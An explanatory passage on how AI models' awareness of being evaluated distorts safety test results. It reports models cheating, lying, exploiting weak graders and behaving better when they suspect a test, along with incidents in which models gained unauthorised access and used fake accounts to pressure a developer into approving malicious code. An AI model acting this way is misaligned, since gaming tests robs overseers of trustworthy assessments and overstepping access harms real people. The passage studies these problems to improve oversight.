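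The effect on a forecast could be large. Suppose a model cheats in 7% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 34% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 80% of test tasks but only 10% of real ones, it will cheat in about 12% of test tasks and about 31% of real ones. The true gap could be wider, because the model may have suspected a test in some of the runs that produced the 34%.

Test suspicion can also distort comparisons between models. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark of temptations to cheat, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw, and peralice's impression was that it lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. An assessor relying on the benchmark might therefore overestimate the difference between the two models.

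#### Measuring the effect of suspicion

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, defines evaluation invariance as how consistently a model behaves whether or not it believes that it is being evaluated. This is a form of stability in which the perturbation is a change in the model's belief about its situation.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, uses a slightly different measure. An investigator uses interpretability tools to look for signs of test awareness in the model's internal states, and a judge scores each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

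According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. Without that estimate, an assessor cannot correct the test results. They could get a rough estimate by running each task with and without a cue that it is a test, as peralice did. But finding no difference would be inconclusive if the model took both versions for tests.

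Hidden states share this problem with behaviour if researchers record them during the same tests. A probe for deception, for example, could be stable and accurate across every test transcript and still be unreliable in ordinary use. In March, METR (2026) warned in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 that test awareness might weaken the alignment assessment.

#### Two explanations for better behaviour

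A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard it can be to interpret an improvement. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

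XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested. Both can produce the same test results, but an improvement due to training may carry over to deployment, while much of an improvement due to awareness of testing could disappear.

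A model can also be wrong about being in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. An assessor therefore needs to know how a model behaves both when it believes its actions have consequences and when it believes they don't.

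### Forecasting motivations from training

Some researchers propose modelling how a system's motivations develop during training. A model could behave well in a test because it shares its developers' aims or because it is motivated to pass the test, so behaviour alone may not distinguish the two motivations. The training history may provide further evidence because it shows what the model was rewarded for and in what order.

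The researchers tried this with small agents in a maze. Each agent learned to reach one kind of object, such as a black plus sign, and then another, such as a red circle. They then placed two objects in the maze and recorded which one the agent pursued. The 24 combinations of shape and colour form 276 pairs.

A simple model gives each combination a value v and predicts that the agent will choose object a over object b with probability

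1 / (1 + exp(v_b − v_a)).

If the values are 2 and 1, the agent chooses the first object 73% of the time. For each agent, 24 values summarised the 276 choice probabilities well. The researchers also modelled how training changes these values, and the model could predict the choices of agents trained on goal sequences that had not been used to fit it.

The method has not yet been shown to work for language models, whose motivations may not reduce to a short list of values. It also assumes that patterns learned from one set of training processes will hold for new ones, so, like any stability measure, it would need to be tested on held-out cases. An outside assessor would need detailed information about each stage of training, which only the developer can supply.
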